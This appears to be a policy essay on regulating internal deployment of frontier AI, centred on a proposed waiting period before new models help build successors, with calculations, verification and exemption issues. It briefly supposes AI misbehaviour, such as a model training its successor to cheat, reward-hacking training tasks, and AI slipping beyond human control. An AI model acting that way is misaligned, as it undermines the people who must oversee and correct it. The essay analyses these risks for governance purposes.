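New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on disclosure, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, and using a model only for internal work generally doesn't count as putting it on the market. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for sources of systemic risk. But the main report on a model is due when the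 model goes on the market. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the market, but this power is of little use if the company never meant to sell the model.

### Compliance frameworks

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its published framework, which gives the company a good reason to promise less in it. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Thezvi takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to.

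A company may have an honest reason to keep two documents, such as wanting room to experiment in a policy that isn't legally enforced. But which document contains a promise about internal models can affect whether that promise is legally binding. Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If the compliance framework doesn't repeat that commitment, Anthropic could probably break it without breaching its legal duty to follow the framework. OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a similar gap because it covers internally deployed models only "in some cases".

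Some legal duties apply whichever document a company uses. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that materially changes the framework the law requires must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. These rules make it harder to lie about a safeguard or quietly drop one, but they don't require companies to adopt any.

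A legislature could close much of the gap by setting a minimum requirement in law. The law might require a risk assessment before any new frontier model gets permission to change training, grading, monitoring or security systems, with the results sent to the state the same week instead of the same quarter.

### Washington and London in December 2026

There is no bill in Congress for Amodei's speed limit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's recent announcements, points out that his essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee. According to thezvi, Amodei does endorse the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which he presents as ways to restrain China.

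The main argument over a federal AI law has been about preemption, which would stop states from applying their own rules. Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state regulation without replacing it with federal law. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Thezvi strongly agrees with him on both points.

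Anthropic's lobbying had been less ambitious. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company was promoting in Congress, and the full 37 pages leaked three days later. Tech Trenches says the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would update the language on overriding state rules.

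Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That test would rarely stop automated AI research. If a model is training its successor to cheat, for example, the damage may be a year away, and nobody can say how large it will be. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, and its next draft should show whether it has.

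The White House is another obstacle. Amodei notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, but President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Britain's Labour government came to power promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which argued for a law banning the pursuit of superintelligence.

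A year later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is concentrating on an international agreement, a "Manchester compact" on AI that he wants the G20 countries to sign. He told a parliamentary committee that AI building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists the compact's four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public.

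IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham has also set up a cabinet committee on AI and that the UK's AI Security Institute is due to propose international technical standards. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is about protecting essential services and data centres from attack, not about how companies develop models.

Making independent checks compulsory would help with internal deployment, but the summit isn't until 27–28 November 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to become capable of replacing a company's research staff during 2027, so the compact could easily come too late to control that development.

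### What Amodei proposes

In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing for four kinds of risk, including automated R&D (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay extends the duties to models that are never released. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the essay's main passages.

Each time a company began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, it would have to assess the risks, covering alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that the safeguards worked as described. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a defined procedure so that officials couldn't act arbitrarily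 or in secret.

The power to block is the largest change from existing law. Lifland supports it, although he expects unavoidable disputes over individual decisions because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. He would rather have the government make the decisions than trust companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits. That seems right, particularly for internal deployment, where the company gains most from going ahead and holds most of the evidence.

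The waiting period is meant to separate ordinary use of AI in research from full recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving later models. During those two weeks, staff can use the model for safety testing and alignment work once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use, according to Revista EyN's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*.

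### How a wait slows the loop

Suppose a company needs each new model to build the next one, but must wait W days before using it. Even if the research took no time, the company could complete at most 365/W generations a year. That is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

If a generation takes P days of work, a waiting period of W days lengthens it to P + W days and cuts the pace by W/(P + W). With 90 days of work, a 14-day wait cuts the pace by 14/104, or about 13%, and a 60-day wait cuts it by 60/150, or 40%. The table gives the number of generations a year, with the cut in brackets.

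| Work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 (13%) | 2.4 (40%) | 2.0 (50%) |
| 45 days | 8.1 | 6.2 (24%) | 3.5 (57%) | 2.7 (67%) |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 (58%) | 5.2 (86%) | 3.7 (90%) |

The wait slows a fast company much more than a slow one. Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait has little effect on today's research but would greatly slow a runaway self-improvement loop. If AI had halved the work on each generation from 180 days to 90, a 90-day wait would cancel the speedup.

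Even a short fixed wait would also rule out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, provided every loop of self-improvement had to include it, because such an explosion requires the time per loop to approach zero. Growth could still be alarmingly fast, because the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions, most importantly that the company makes no progress during the wait. In reality, its researchers keep working with the previous model. If research goes 80% as fast with the old model as with the new one, a 60-day wait delays the company by only 12 days (20% of 60), and the interval between generations rises from 90 days to 102. The pace falls by about 12% instead of 40%. A 14-day wait delays the company by less than three days and cuts the pace by 3%.

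The calculation also assumes that a company trains its models one after another. A company can train several at once, so it might finish far more than four in a year under a 90-day wait. The four-model limit applies only to a chain in which each model helps to build the next.

If a waiting period applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could avoid it by dividing a large improvement into small updates, none of which triggers the rule. Drafters could prevent this by requiring each update to be compared with the best model that has already completed its wait, rather than with the previous update. The rule should also cover unfinished versions, or a company could use a model to develop its successor before finishing the model's training.

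A 60-day wait for every new model would also give a company a reason to save up its improvements and train fewer, more capable models. Larger jumps in capability are harder to predict, and an early-warning level close to the main threshold may not give warning of them.

### Whether the wait is long enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control, so a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by 84 days. The true delay would probably be shorter, because he says six generations may be a gross overestimate and he assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

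Lifland's modelling supports him on the size of the effect. If the 14-day rule applied throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two weeks and the broader Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide distributions, but they fit the simple calculation above, in which a company with a good previous model loses only part of each wait.

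Amodei replied that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique before it matters more.

A waiting period is meant to give people time to study the model as well as to slow its successors, and 14 days is too short for that study. METR's reviews of Anthropic's February sabotage report appeared 29 days after the report, and its assessment of acceleration took eleven weeks. A 60-day wait would have allowed enough time for the reviews, and a 90-day wait enough for the assessment as well. This extra time for study is a better argument for the longer period than the few months of delay it would bring.

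Häggström and Lifland would go much further. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Lifland wants a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

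Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45, halving a company's research compute would slow its progress by about 27%. That is more than twice the effect of a 60-day wait with a good previous model. A compute limit also wouldn't require anyone to judge which models are significantly better, but it would slow safety research unless the law set aside compute for it.

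Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

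In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two views are compatible, since a company can lose customers during a delay that doesn't slow the technology much. The main benefit of the delay is probably better security. Anthropic says it moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

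### Verification and the safety exemption

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the six-week delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original date, and they won't see the training run begin. The 14-day rule has the same problem, because Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check it, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the records.

This objection is correct about the announcement but shouldn't rule out the idea. A company has to load a model onto chips to use it, and can log every job that does so. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare those logs with the date training ended if the company let them see both. Companies also face some legal pressure to report truthfully. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. If it falsely claimed to have kept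 to the 14 days, it might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

Logs would record that a team used the model but not whether the work was really about safety. Anthropic decides that for itself, and safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, researchers might ask the new model to find training exercises that reward cheating. Removing those exercises makes the next model more honest. It also makes the model better at programming, because it can no longer score well without solving the problem.

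A loose reading of the exemption could undo much of the wait's effect. In the example where the old model is 80% as useful, a 60-day wait cuts the pace by about 12%. If exempt work gave the company half of the new model's extra benefit straight away, the cut would fall to about 6%.

Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies. That would help, but a rule about how results are used would be easier to enforce than one about intentions. The company could use the new model for any approved safety work, provided that it did not use the resulting code, data or findings to make later models more capable until the waiting period ended. Urgent security fixes could be an exception. Researchers could then start the safety work at once, and the company would gain nothing by labelling capabilities research as safety work.

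### Rivals abroad and captured regulators

Critics also worry that China would ignore an American speed limit. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days could delay TED-AI by up to five months. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one.

So the proposal is manageable if the lead is at the upper end of that range but risky if it is at the lower end. Amodei would protect the lead with controls on chip exports, and thezvi thinks it is more secure than Amodei does, because China would find it harder to advance the frontier than to follow. The lead is too short for the years of delay that Lifland wants, so he strongly emphasizes an international deal. The short lead also limits Amodei's proposed power to extend the wait, since an agency that lengthened it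 to six months would soon face pressure to shorten it again.

Domestic rivals are the more immediate problem for Anthropic's voluntary rule. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, and that Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove much of Anthropic's disadvantage.

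Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would be the plan's weak point. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects the established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches says that a company that has just raised $81 billion can bear the cost of government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait much more easily than a small laboratory trying to catch up.

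Cost is a stronger concern for the tests than for the wait. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a company that is catching up can use its newest model immediately, so the wait favours newcomers. Licensing and testing cost roughly the same for companies of any size, but a law could require the government to pay for them.

A fixed waiting period is less vulnerable to regulatory capture than a safety case, because it leaves the regulator less to decide and companies less to lobby about. The regulator would still have discretion over the exemption, the extension and the definition of a significantly better model. Amodei's defined procedure would offer some protection against capture in these decisions. So would his proposal to let states pass stricter laws, because a company would then have to capture several regulators instead of one. It would help more to make the agency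 publish its reasons each time it granted an exemption or changed the length of the wait.

### Responses from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. It would also require companies to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, but it doesn't mention a waiting period.

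OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which it describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Developers can measure perplexity before anyone uses a model for research, so they don't have to wait to observe a speedup. But later training can make a model much better at research while barely improving its perplexity, so the score would make a poor threshold on its own. OpenAI says it should be used alongside other evaluations. The company thinks the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal has no number, timetable or enforcement body.

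OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but that companies shouldn't wait for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's first essay in September as pointing in the right direction, with details still to settle, according to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026). In July he had proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. That review would be twice as long as Anthropic's wait, but it is timed from the launch, and by then a company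 might have been using the model for months to help develop its successor.
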